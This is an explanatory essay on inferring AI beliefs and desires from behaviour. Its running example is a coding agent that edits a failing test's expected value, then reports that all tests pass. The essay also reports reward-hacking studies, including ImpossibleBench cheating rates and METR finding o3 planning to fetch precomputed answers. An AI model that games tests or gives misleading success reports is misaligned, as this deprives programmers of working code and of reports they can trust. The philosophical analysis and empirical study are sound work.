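# Inferring an AI system's beliefs and desires from its behaviour

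## What it means to say that an AI system believes or wants something

People often explain what an AI system does by saying what it believes and wants. They might say that a chess program castles because it "wants" to protect its king, or that a chatbot gets the date wrong because it "believes" it is still last year. Philosophers argued for decades over what such statements mean about people and animals, and they now also debate what they mean about language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most observers' only evidence is what the system says and does, and how much that evidence can establish is disputed.

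A coding agent is a language model that can open files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Suppose a programmer has a function that counts certain integers and a test that expects the answer 3. The function returns 2, so the test fails. The programmer tells the agent to make the test pass. The agent changes the 3 in the test file to a 2, reruns the tests and reports that everything passes.

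The system may have believed the 3 was a mistake and wanted the programmer to have correct software. Or it may have believed the test was correct and wanted a passing result by the shortest route. It's also possible that the words "believe" and "want" don't apply here.

Researchers have measured how often AI agents cheat on programming tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of standard programming problems so that they contradicted the written specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass counted as cheating, since no honest solution could pass. GPT-5, the strongest model tried, passed 76 percent of the problems in one set of large software tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, explicitly gamed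 tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases up to this summer, including from newer models, but finds mixed results on whether more capable models do it more often. The word "cheating" suggests a motive, but *ImpossibleBench* defines it by test results alone, so attributing a motive to the agents is a further claim.

### Belief, desire and the explanation of an action

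Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that this requires no reflection, and that most of an adult's beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. Belief is one of the propositional attitudes (attitudes, for short), which are states that relate a subject to a proposition. A proposition is whatever a sentence expresses. A programmer can have different attitudes to the same proposition, for example by believing, fearing or hoping that the test is faulty. For AI, the difference between attitudes can be large. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a system that believes a war has broken out with a system that has the war as its goal.

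Beliefs and desires also fail in different ways. If the agent believes that the test is faulty when it is sound, the agent is mistaken. If it wants the test to pass and the test fails, its desire is unsatisfied, but it has not made a mistake. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. Both kinds of state come in degrees. Chalmers calls the degree of a belief "credence" and the corresponding measure of desire "utility". Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of rain.

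Desire is harder to define than belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The definition mentions belief because if a desire were just a disposition to act so as to bring something about, a person who stutters would count as wanting to stutter, and a chatbot that overuses a stock phrase would count as wanting to use it. Even with belief included, the definition covers some cases that nobody would call desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault and who, out of nerves, becomes prone to serve in just that way.

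Neither a belief nor a desire explains an action alone. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off water and would rather stay dry. Philosophers who define mental states by their causes and effects say roughly that if a subject believes that doing A would lead to E, desires E, and has no stronger desire against it, the subject will typically form an intention to do A. In the less flattering account of the coding agent, E is a report of success, A is changing the 3 to a 2, and whatever desire the agent has to leave tests alone is too weak to stop it. In the more flattering account, the agent makes the same edit because it wants correct software and believes that the 3 is a mistake.

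In the 1960s, Donald Davidson added the condition that a person's reason for acting must cause the action. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) outlines his account, in which a reason consists of a belief and a favourable attitude. People can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Likewise, an AI agent might register that a test is faulty but edit it only because editing is the quickest way to finish.

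### Evidence for an attitude, or the attitude itself

Suppose that the agent acts, in one project after another, like someone who wants tests to pass no matter what. We can ask whether this behaviour is evidence that the agent has that desire (the evidence question), and whether behaving this way across enough circumstances is all there is to having it (the constitution question). People often conflate the two, which causes much confusion about AI.

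The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two views of belief using an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head. Some philosophers say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever his head contains, because belief depends on the pattern of what he does and would do. Among them are interpretationists, who hold that a system has a belief if and only if the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes it. Others regard his behaviour as an outward sign of belief, which could be misleading. Alan Turing proposed to test machines by conversation, but pauldfr remarks in *What does it mean to have a mind?* that it is unclear whether Turing took passing as strong evidence of thought or as all that thinking amounts to.

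People can act against their beliefs, at least in the short run. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had strong reason to act as if he approved. A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the man's dispositions include what he would say if the political climate changed. This reply has some force, but it counts far more behaviour as relevant than an observer could ever record. So even if a belief is nothing more than a pattern of such dispositions, one edited test is a small sample of that pattern, and we still have to ask how strongly it supports attributing the belief.

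Somebody who answers no needs a further reason to think that the inner state tends to accompany the behaviour. Such a reason is easy to find for other people, because they have bodies and histories like one's own. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, concede that there is less to go on with a chatbot. They still argue that ascribing beliefs and desires is a reasonable default when a system converses coherently and knowledgeably, provided one drops the ascription if a better explanation appears. One can accept this answer to the evidence question without deciding what belief consists of. The opposite mistake, which is just as common, is to conclude that an agent has a desire because that description predicts its behaviour well. The conclusion follows only on a particular view of what desires are.

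METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 planning to beat a speed test by fetching the answer that the scoring program had already computed (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). When METR then asked o3 whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. The ten answers are good evidence that o3 could tell, when asked, that the plan was unwelcome. They are weaker evidence that it had made this judgement while planning, and they provide almost no evidence about what caused the action, which is Davidson's question.

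### What counts as behaviour for a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts them further, using sample conversations, people's ratings of replies, and tasks that a program can score, such as code that must pass tests. This last kind of training strengthens whatever scores well, as Rogero stresses, including routes to a high score that the designers never intended. To use the finished model, someone supplies a prompt: standing instructions, a request and, for a coding agent, the contents of files. The network turns the prompt into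 a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations, and finally into a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and a lower "temperature" T favours the top-scoring ones. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the resulting text contains a tool call, such as a request to change a file, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back in.

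Behaviour is whatever an observer can record from outside the system: text, choices, tool calls, and how often each occurs under a given input. The internals are the weights and activations. Frequencies matter because outputs are sampled at random, so running an edited prompt once shows only one of the outputs the system might give. METR ran o3 twenty times on each of several versions of a prompt. The model planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs with the original wording, in 80 percent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 95 percent when the prompt told it to use only methods the designer likely intended. Chance could easily explain the higher rate with the last instruction, since the difference is 19 runs against 16.

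The prompt matters at least as much. On another set of altered problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent by replacing the loosest instructions, to follow the specification and pass all tests, with the strictest, to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They judged the data available at the time suggestive but not decisive. The 91-point drop does not necessarily count against stable goals, since a conscientious contractor would also behave differently under those two sets of instructions.

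Output probabilities are harder to classify, but it seems best to count them as behaviour, even when an observer lacks access to them, because they are the network's final product and summarise what the model is disposed to write. Chalmers distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens in between, but he does not say where output probabilities belong. They resemble internals in that they are computed before any token appears, are never shown to the user of a chat window, and carry information about words the model could have written but did not. However, anyone can estimate them from outside by submitting the same prompt many times at a fixed temperature. If the true probability is 0.8, twenty runs give an estimate with a standard error of about nine percentage points, and two thousand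 runs bring it below one.

Token probabilities are easy to misread. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the word "yes", that is the probability that it will write "yes", and we need a further argument to conclude that it has a credence of 0.9 that the answer is yes. Evaluators also can't read off the probability of an action such as editing a test, because countless different strings of tokens would carry it out. In practice, they run the agent many times and count how often it takes the action.

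Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. This text counts as behaviour because the program samples it like any other text, but developers often withhold it, so outsiders may have to do without it. When METR wanted to check o3's reasoning for exploits, it built a classifier and gave it to OpenAI, which ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back 25 examples. Users and most outside evaluators have only behavioural access, and no more of it than METR had here. The developer can inspect everything, as can anyone who downloads a model with published weights.

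### Consciousness, and what depends on the answer

None of the definitions so far includes feeling. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with the pain of a stubbed toe, and many psychologists see no contradiction in unconscious attitudes and motives. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, therefore sets consciousness aside when he asks whether language models have beliefs and desires. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly hold that behaviour can support a claim about belief long before it supports a claim about experience, because the requirements for belief are modest. Galen Strawson, by contrast, holds that believing or desiring anything requires consciousness, and he understands desire as a disposition to take pleasure in something's seeming to be so. If he is right, evidence that a machine has desires can be no stronger than the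 evidence that it feels.

Some purposes don't require attributing beliefs or desires to an AI system. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, decided to define cheating on an evaluation by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That is sensible when the aim is a valid score. Beliefs and desires are more useful to a programmer who wants to predict what an agent will do. Suppose the programmer makes the test file read-only. An agent that wanted correct software and believed the test was faulty should report the fault, whereas an agent that wanted to pass should look for another way to do so, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. They also found that GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54 to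 9 percent when it could flag a problem for a human and stop, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to pass no matter what.

How far to trust a system also depends on what it believes and wants. In the programmer's case, the report "All tests pass" is true but misleading. Clearer instructions may be enough if the agent misunderstood the request, but if it understood and went ahead anyway, its other reports need checking too. There is also the opposite risk, that people trust a system because it talks like a person. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Shevlin worries about users who invest in an AI companion because they believe it has feelings, when it may not.

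A system has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. Moral standing depends mostly on consciousness, so behaviour that establishes a belief may not show whether the system has it. Whether behaviour that establishes a desire would show this depends on what desire is. On the action-based account, the coding agent could want its tests to pass and feel nothing when they fail. On Strawson's account, showing that the agent wanted this would also show that it can be pleased and displeased, which would give a programmer some reason to care how things go for it.

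## Reading beliefs and desires into a system from its behaviour

To work out what the coding agent believed and wanted, a programmer can look for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of what it did, then check whether they predict what it does next. Some philosophers think this kind of interpretation does more than gather evidence. On their view, called internal projection, an interpreter fits beliefs and desires to a system's behaviour and then assigns them to its inner states, so that an inner state counts as a belief because of its part in that behaviour. Philosophers have defended this idea for more than fifty years, though the term "internal projection" has no settled use.

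Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this approach. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and claimed that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

Dennett starts from the discovery that predicting a system by its beliefs and desires works, and only then looks for internal states to treat as representations. Many people expect the reverse order, in which one finds a belief inside the head and uses it to explain the behaviour. He thinks that only a state's role in regulating the system's behaviour could make it a representation. So an engineer who could read every activation in the coding agent would still need to know how the agent behaves before picking out any of them as its belief that the test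 is faulty. Representationalists, who hold that a belief requires an inner state with the right content, do not accept that behaviour settles the matter.

### The intentional stance

Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that it will do what its designer built it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has filled it with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to desire, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those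 desires.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but they normally don't know it because it doesn't matter to them. A false belief needs a special explanation, which Dennett points out consists mostly of true beliefs. For instance, a man falsely believes something because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones had no wish to deceive him. For desires, one starts with those that need no further reason, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. One also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires.

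The coding agent's beliefs are fairly easy to fill in by these rules. It has read the function, the test and the instruction, so it should believe that the function returns 2, that the test expects 3 and that changing either could make the test pass. Its desires are harder to infer, because we can't assume that it wants food or comfort. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong post, points out that the reasoning is circular, since we select beliefs by their relevance to the system's desires, and many of its desires by what it believes to be useful. With people, we can avoid this circularity by starting from familiar basic desires. With the coding agent, we could start from what the programmer asked for or from what its training rewarded, but in a case like the edited test, the two may differ.

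One could also ask the agent what it wants. Dennett counts a person's freely given word as the best evidence of desire, and nobody could guess that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy unless the diner said so. But Dennett adds that language often forces people to be more precise than their desires are, as when a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Someone who attends only to such statements may conclude that beliefs and desires are sentences stored in the head. A similar caution applies to chatbots, since a chatbot asked to choose between two options will usually give a definite answer, whether or not it has an equally definite preference.

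Even when the stance works, it leaves out a lot of detail. In chess, it typically narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. An interpreter can't use it to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but may predict with confidence that the politician will side with the unions against his party. Dennett regards this lack of detail as a strength, because an interpreter can chain predictions together without calculating every movement in between. Similarly, a programmer may be able to predict that the coding agent will get its test to pass without knowing which commands it will use.

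### From thermostats to inner representations

In the language of the intentional stance, a thermostat switches off the boiler when it believes that the room is warm enough. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but it isn't clear that the beliefs are about heat. An engineer could attach the same mechanism to different equipment and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can say only that it believes some quantity is too high or too low.

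Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it that the room is cold, and enough geography to infer that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel and buys from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes its internal organisation more complicated, gives its individual states larger roles, and makes the device harder to put to another use without rebuilding it. Eventually, only one interpretation of its states is practically possible, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. It gets closer to having the kind of representation of the world that people have, but there is no single step at which it acquires a representation.

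Only a system with a complex internal organisation could behave flexibly enough to meet the behavioural criterion, but the criterion doesn't specify what form that organisation must take. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that belief-desire descriptions capture a real pattern in people's behaviour. He distinguishes this from the claim that a matching pattern exists in their brains. The best-known version of this second claim is the language of thought hypothesis, according to which each belief corresponds to an internal state built from parts, much as a sentence is built from words.

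Dennett thought that a loose version of this hypothesis was probably right. When engineers design a system to handle ten percent more words, for example, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, yet the brain copes with an almost unlimited range of new material. Language is the only system we know that can do this, so brains may well use something similar. But this argument rests on the lack of known alternatives, and Dennett insisted that people could have beliefs even if the hypothesis was false. On his view, if researchers found no separate state for "the test is faulty" in a language model, they would not have shown that it lacked that belief.

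### Why the patterns are objective

If having beliefs depends on how well a method of prediction works, it might also seem to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone, as engineers can with a thermostat. From the Martians' point of view, we might then seem to have no beliefs.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. They would still miss the pattern unless they saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner tell her husband on the telephone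 to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss, and predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, and cannot understand how the Earthling did it with so little information. People choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but their choice does not determine whether its predictions succeed.

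Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this more precise with a printed grid of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Someone can transmit the grid dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or just state the rule. If the printer randomly turns some black dots white and some white dots black, the sender must state the rule and add corrections. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it. A standard result in information theory gives the average cost of the corrections. If each dot has the wrong colour with probability q, an efficient code needs about

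900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

When q is 0.25, the corrections take about 730 bits, which leaves 170 to state the rule. The stripes are therefore a real pattern even with a quarter of the dots wrong. When q is 0.5, the corrections take all 900 bits, so the stripes are no longer a real pattern.

By the same definition, a desire can be real even if the system sometimes acts against it. "It wants its tests to pass", together with a list of exceptions, might summarise a thousand runs of the coding agent. But the definition is generous, because a summary that saves even a single bit describes a real pattern. Dennett also accepts that two people can do well by betting on different patterns in the same data, which raises the problem of rival interpretations that fit equally well.

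His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a vast configuration of cells could work as a computer and play chess. An observer who knew this could predict its next move by asking what the best move was, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations. This shortcut is useful even to an observer who can see every cell and knows the rule exactly. Someone who has downloaded a language model's weights is in roughly the same position, able to calculate each output exactly but still preferring to ask what the model is trying to do.

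If Davidson was right that a person's reason must cause the action, then a pattern must be able to cause things, though it may seem too insubstantial to do so. Dennett responds with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by would form the relevant belief, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. Dennett counts a factor that can be varied and tested in this way as a cause. This may not satisfy Davidson's condition. The example shows that beliefs make a difference to what people do in general, but Davidson wanted to know which of their reasons a particular person acted on.

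### Three meanings of "projection"

The internal-projection view doesn't imply that the interpreter has put something into the system that isn't there, although the word "projection" can suggest this. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists calculate from the forces on an object. Nobody expects to find a special particle there, and the centre of gravity of a ring lies in the hole, but there are still right and wrong answers about where it is.

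People also use "projection" for treating one's own mind as a model of somebody else's. According to simulation theory, we understand others largely by imagining ourselves in their position and noticing what we would then believe, want or do. Willard Van Orman Quine similarly described talk of attitudes as a kind of acting. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's summary of a consensus he saw emerging from this line of thought. According to that consensus, beliefs do not, strictly speaking, exist, but talk of them is indispensable in practice and belongs to what Quine called an "essentially dramatic" idiom.

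Simulation theory is about how people ascribe beliefs and desires, so one can accept it and still think that facts about the brain make those ascriptions true. It also gives a reason for caution about AI, because a programmer who imagines editing the test may picture being tired or afraid of a deadline, which may have nothing to do with why the agent edited it. Under Dennett's rules, an interpreter instead works out what the system ought to believe and want given its own situation, though in practice interpreters will often consult their own reactions to decide what is reasonable.

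*Grokking the Intentional Stance* makes the more radical suggestion that people apply the intentional stance to themselves. Dennett had argued only that intelligent beings who observe, predict and communicate can't avoid regarding themselves as having beliefs and desires. The post suggests that even the beliefs and desires we experience from within result from one part of the mind applying the stance to other parts, or to the whole. If so, people are wrong to contrast their own "real" desires with the merely ascribed desires of a machine. The post supports this with a conjecture about how the brain models itself, but presents no experiments. Another problem is that whatever applies the stance must already take something to be the case, which looks like believing. Perhaps a simpler process could apply the stance, but then we need an account of that process that doesn't presuppose belief.

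Dennett reports that Paul Churchland regarded what a person says as a one-dimensional projection of a much more complicated brain state, much as a flat shadow is a projection of a solid object. Dennett agreed that words can make the states behind them look more definite than they are.

### Ideal interpreters and dispositions

Davidson imagined a radical interpreter, who begins with no knowledge of what a speaker believes or what his words mean. She might notice that he says "es regnet" when it is raining, along with many similar connections. She needs some idea of his beliefs to work out what his words mean, and vice versa, so she assumes that he is mostly right about his surroundings and revises her guesses about both together. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn.

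David Lewis posed a similar puzzle about an imaginary subject called Karl, but for a different purpose. As Byrne points out in *Interpretivism*, Lewis used the interpreter only as a device for asking how the other facts about Karl determine what he believes, not how anyone could find out what he believes. Lewis was therefore asking the constitution question. Davidson links it to the evidence question by claiming that an interpreter who had all the evidence could learn everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs.

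Byrne states the shared idea in Dennett and Davidson as follows:

x believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.

On interpretivism as Byrne defines it, we can know that this formula holds without investigating any particular mind. The formula would be empty if "ideal" just meant "always right about beliefs", so a defender has to say what information the interpreter has and how she reasons. In Byrne's reading, Dennett's interpreter judges as ordinary people do, but without lapses of attention or mistakes about the physical facts, while Davidson's uses a more austere method, like that of someone arriving in an unknown country. Both interpreters have beliefs of their own, so the formula can't explain what belief is to someone who doesn't already have the concept. Byrne takes this as a reason to deny that the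 formula specifies what belief consists in.

Dispositionalism defines belief without appealing to an interpreter. On this view, to believe the test is faulty is to be disposed to act and speak as if it were, for example by mentioning the fault when asked and by not relying on the test's result. Some versions include dispositions to have certain feelings and conscious thoughts, such as surprise if the test turned out to be sound. Superficialism is the more general view that belief depends on such surface patterns and not on the mechanisms that produce them. The alien Rudolfo would count as a believer on this view, whatever is inside his head. Whether a language model could count depends partly on what the surface includes. If it includes conscious experience, a model that behaved exactly as a believer would might still have only part of the pattern.

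### New names and the beliefs of language models

One way to resist attributing attitudes to language models is to think of them as like libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues call them a "cultural technology", which passes on what people have already written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops this idea into bibliotechnism, the view that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their text has meaning only because human text does. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them.

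A model also writes sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can explain these, because the model takes its words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on how people combine words intelligibly. New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human text uses it for him. In a variant of the task, the model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things it names didn't exist until it drew them.

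On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. Bibliotechnists can't say that the model has this intention, so they need to find it in a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates. The people who rate a model's replies during training have intentions, but models trained without such ratings can probably do the task too. The developers have intentions, but two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything. The user normally has intentions, but a random process could have produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising candidate, but they object that readers can learn from things that have no linguistic meaning. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain"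 only on the night before a rainy day, listeners could use the croak to forecast the weather even though the frogs wouldn't be saying anything.

If the model has beliefs and intentions, we can explain the names it invents in the same way as names a person invents. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that this is some evidence for attitudes, and they acknowledge that a bibliotechnist could deny that the invented names refer. The point about random prompts relies on the judgement that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if no user had asked for the name, and someone who thinks of models as libraries may not share that judgement. The argument doesn't favour interpretationism in particular, since any theory on which models have intentions would explain the names equally well.

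Lederman and Mahowald base their case for interpretationism on how well beliefs and desires explain what models do. They judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently, and are easy to derive. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will probably say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle predict this from the training data and weights, but it is far easier to predict it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs can still be useful when the model makes some errors. If it baselessly adds that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps to predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would stop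 being useful, and if its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

Anyone who accepts this account has to let evidence about consistency decide whether a model has beliefs, but doesn't have to say that the model is conscious or especially intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald note that many philosophers attribute beliefs to fish. The requirement that predictions be easy to derive is a harder commitment, because the account must say for whom they should be easy. If the standard is what human beings can manage, Nozick's Martians could say that neither people nor language models have beliefs. Dennett's answer, that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, is available here too, but then having beliefs depends mainly on the pattern and less on how easy it is to use.

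Chalmers avoids some of these commitments with what he calls quasi-interpretivism. On his account, which DeVita quotes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, a system is behaviourally interpretable as believing something if that interpretation makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it in a wide range of cases. Interpretivists say that such a system has the belief, whereas Chalmers says only that it has a quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. A programmer can therefore say that the coding agent quasi-wants its tests to pass, and use this to predict what it will do when the test file is read-only, without taking a position on the constitution question. This doesn't establish whether the agent really wants anything, so anyone who cares about its moral standing needs a further argument.

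### Does the view ascribe attitudes too freely?

The intentional stance works, at least a little, on a wide range of things. Dennett mentions clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning, which an electrician told him wants to find the best way to the ground. If predictability is enough for belief, almost everything seems to have beliefs. DeVita applies this objection to AI. One could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this would not describe what is really happening. He adds that people evolved to read the minds of creatures like themselves, so a chatbot triggering this ability is poor evidence that it has a mind.

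Part of the reply is that the attribution has to improve our predictions. A lectern behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is, but Dennett points out that we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to match. Lederman and Mahowald say much the same about an apple that "wants" to fall. We have no independent way to tell when it has this desire, and gravity gives better predictions. The requirement also rules out some descriptions of AI systems. Saying that the coding agent wanted to change a 3 to a 2 adds nothing to the record of what it did, whereas saying that it wanted a passing test implies that it would look for another way to get one if it couldn't make that change.

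This doesn't rule out the thermostat, whose behaviour does fit its supposed beliefs. Dennett replies that the thermostat has so few connections to the world that its states could equally well be about water or trains, whereas a person's beliefs fit almost no other environment. He thinks the difference is one of degree, with no point at which real belief begins. This is partly a concession, since it means that the thermostat does have very thin beliefs. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the view. If we accept it, we should be careful about what we infer from the word "belief", because hardly anything that matters about human believers is true of thermostats.

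Language models do well on predictive gain, since attributing beliefs and desires to them is often the only practical way to anticipate what they will write. Their richness is harder to judge. A chatbot without tools gets new information about the world only from its users, so it has few ways to check its claims. The coding agent is better connected, because it can open a file, run a test and change course when it gets an error. Neither is much like a thermostat. The same network may underlie both, so the degree to which a system has beliefs would depend on its connections to the world as well as its weights.

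DeVita also objects that AI systems lack the brain states and motives that words such as "know" and "want" refer to. Interpretationists deny that the words refer to anything so specific, so he would need to argue separately that they do. His worry that such words mislead people, which Shanahan also raised, is stronger, but someone could share it, choose different words in public and still think interpretationism is true.

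He also finds quasi-beliefs hollow, and proposes to describe models by how they process information. In a K-state, his counterpart of knowledge, a system takes a query, consults its stored information and returns a single correct answer. In a D-state, his counterpart of desire, it ranks possible outputs relative to a goal and returns the best. These definitions avoid psychological vocabulary, but they don't obviously apply to fewer things than quasi-belief does. A pocket calculator might be in a K-state whenever it adds correctly. And to decide which goal a model's ranking serves, one would often have to look at the model's behaviour, as the interpreter does.

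The hardest cases for the view are systems whose behaviour is convincing but whose mechanism is not. Lederman and Mahowald say that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, would have no beliefs even if it fooled somebody for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table would predict its mistakes better. But that answer depends on the system making mistakes. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a computer on Mars that operates a human body using an enormous list of what a typical person would do in every situation. It never makes a mistake, so its behaviour gives no hint that anything is wrong. Peacocke judged that the body has no attitudes. Byrne finds this debatable, but he notes that an interpretivist could agree with Peacocke by letting the Ideal Interpreter know certain facts about a system's insides. That change would mean giving up the claim that behaviour alone is enough.

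## Why some philosophers require more than behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system with the right pattern of behaviour has beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. Two imaginary cases have led other philosophers to require more than behaviour. Hilary Putnam described people who feel pain but never show it, and Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly but has no intelligence. If both are right, mental states and the behaviour we associate with them can each exist without the other.

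### Pain without pain behaviour

In the 1960s, Putnam argued against logical behaviourism, the view that a statement about someone's mind is really a statement about what they do or would do. He imagined "super-spartans", a people who think it shameful to show pain. The adults have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though pain feels as bad to them as to anyone else. In a milder version of the story they will calmly admit to being in pain, while in a stronger version they talk as if they had never heard of it.

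A behaviourist can reply that the super-spartans are still disposed to cry out, because they would do so if they stopped caring about their code. But this disposition is defined partly by what they care about, and caring is another mental state. What people in pain will do always depends on what else they believe and want, so nobody can define pain in terms of behaviour alone. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to define mental states one at a time. It matters less to Dennett and Davidson, who ascribe beliefs and desires together and never claimed to define each one in terms of behaviour.

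The super-spartan story is also about a feeling, and a similar story about belief would be less convincing. If someone would never, under any circumstances, mention that a test is faulty, allow for it or draw any conclusion from it, it's hard to see why we should say they believe it. Still, the story gives us reason to be careful about inferring from silence that a mental state is absent. If a developer trains a chatbot never to express a preference, its bland answers are poor evidence that it has none.

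### Conversation without intelligence

Block's machine contains an enormous table. Its makers have listed everything that a judge might type in the course of an hour's conversation, and for each possible conversation so far they have chosen one sensible reply. When the judge types something, the machine finds the matching entry and prints the reply beside it. It resembles Peacocke's computer on Mars, except that it only has to talk. We can set out Block's argument as follows:

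1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up its replies in a table could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly.

The first premise only states what "just" means, so a critic has to deny either that the machine could have the capacity or that it would lack intelligence.

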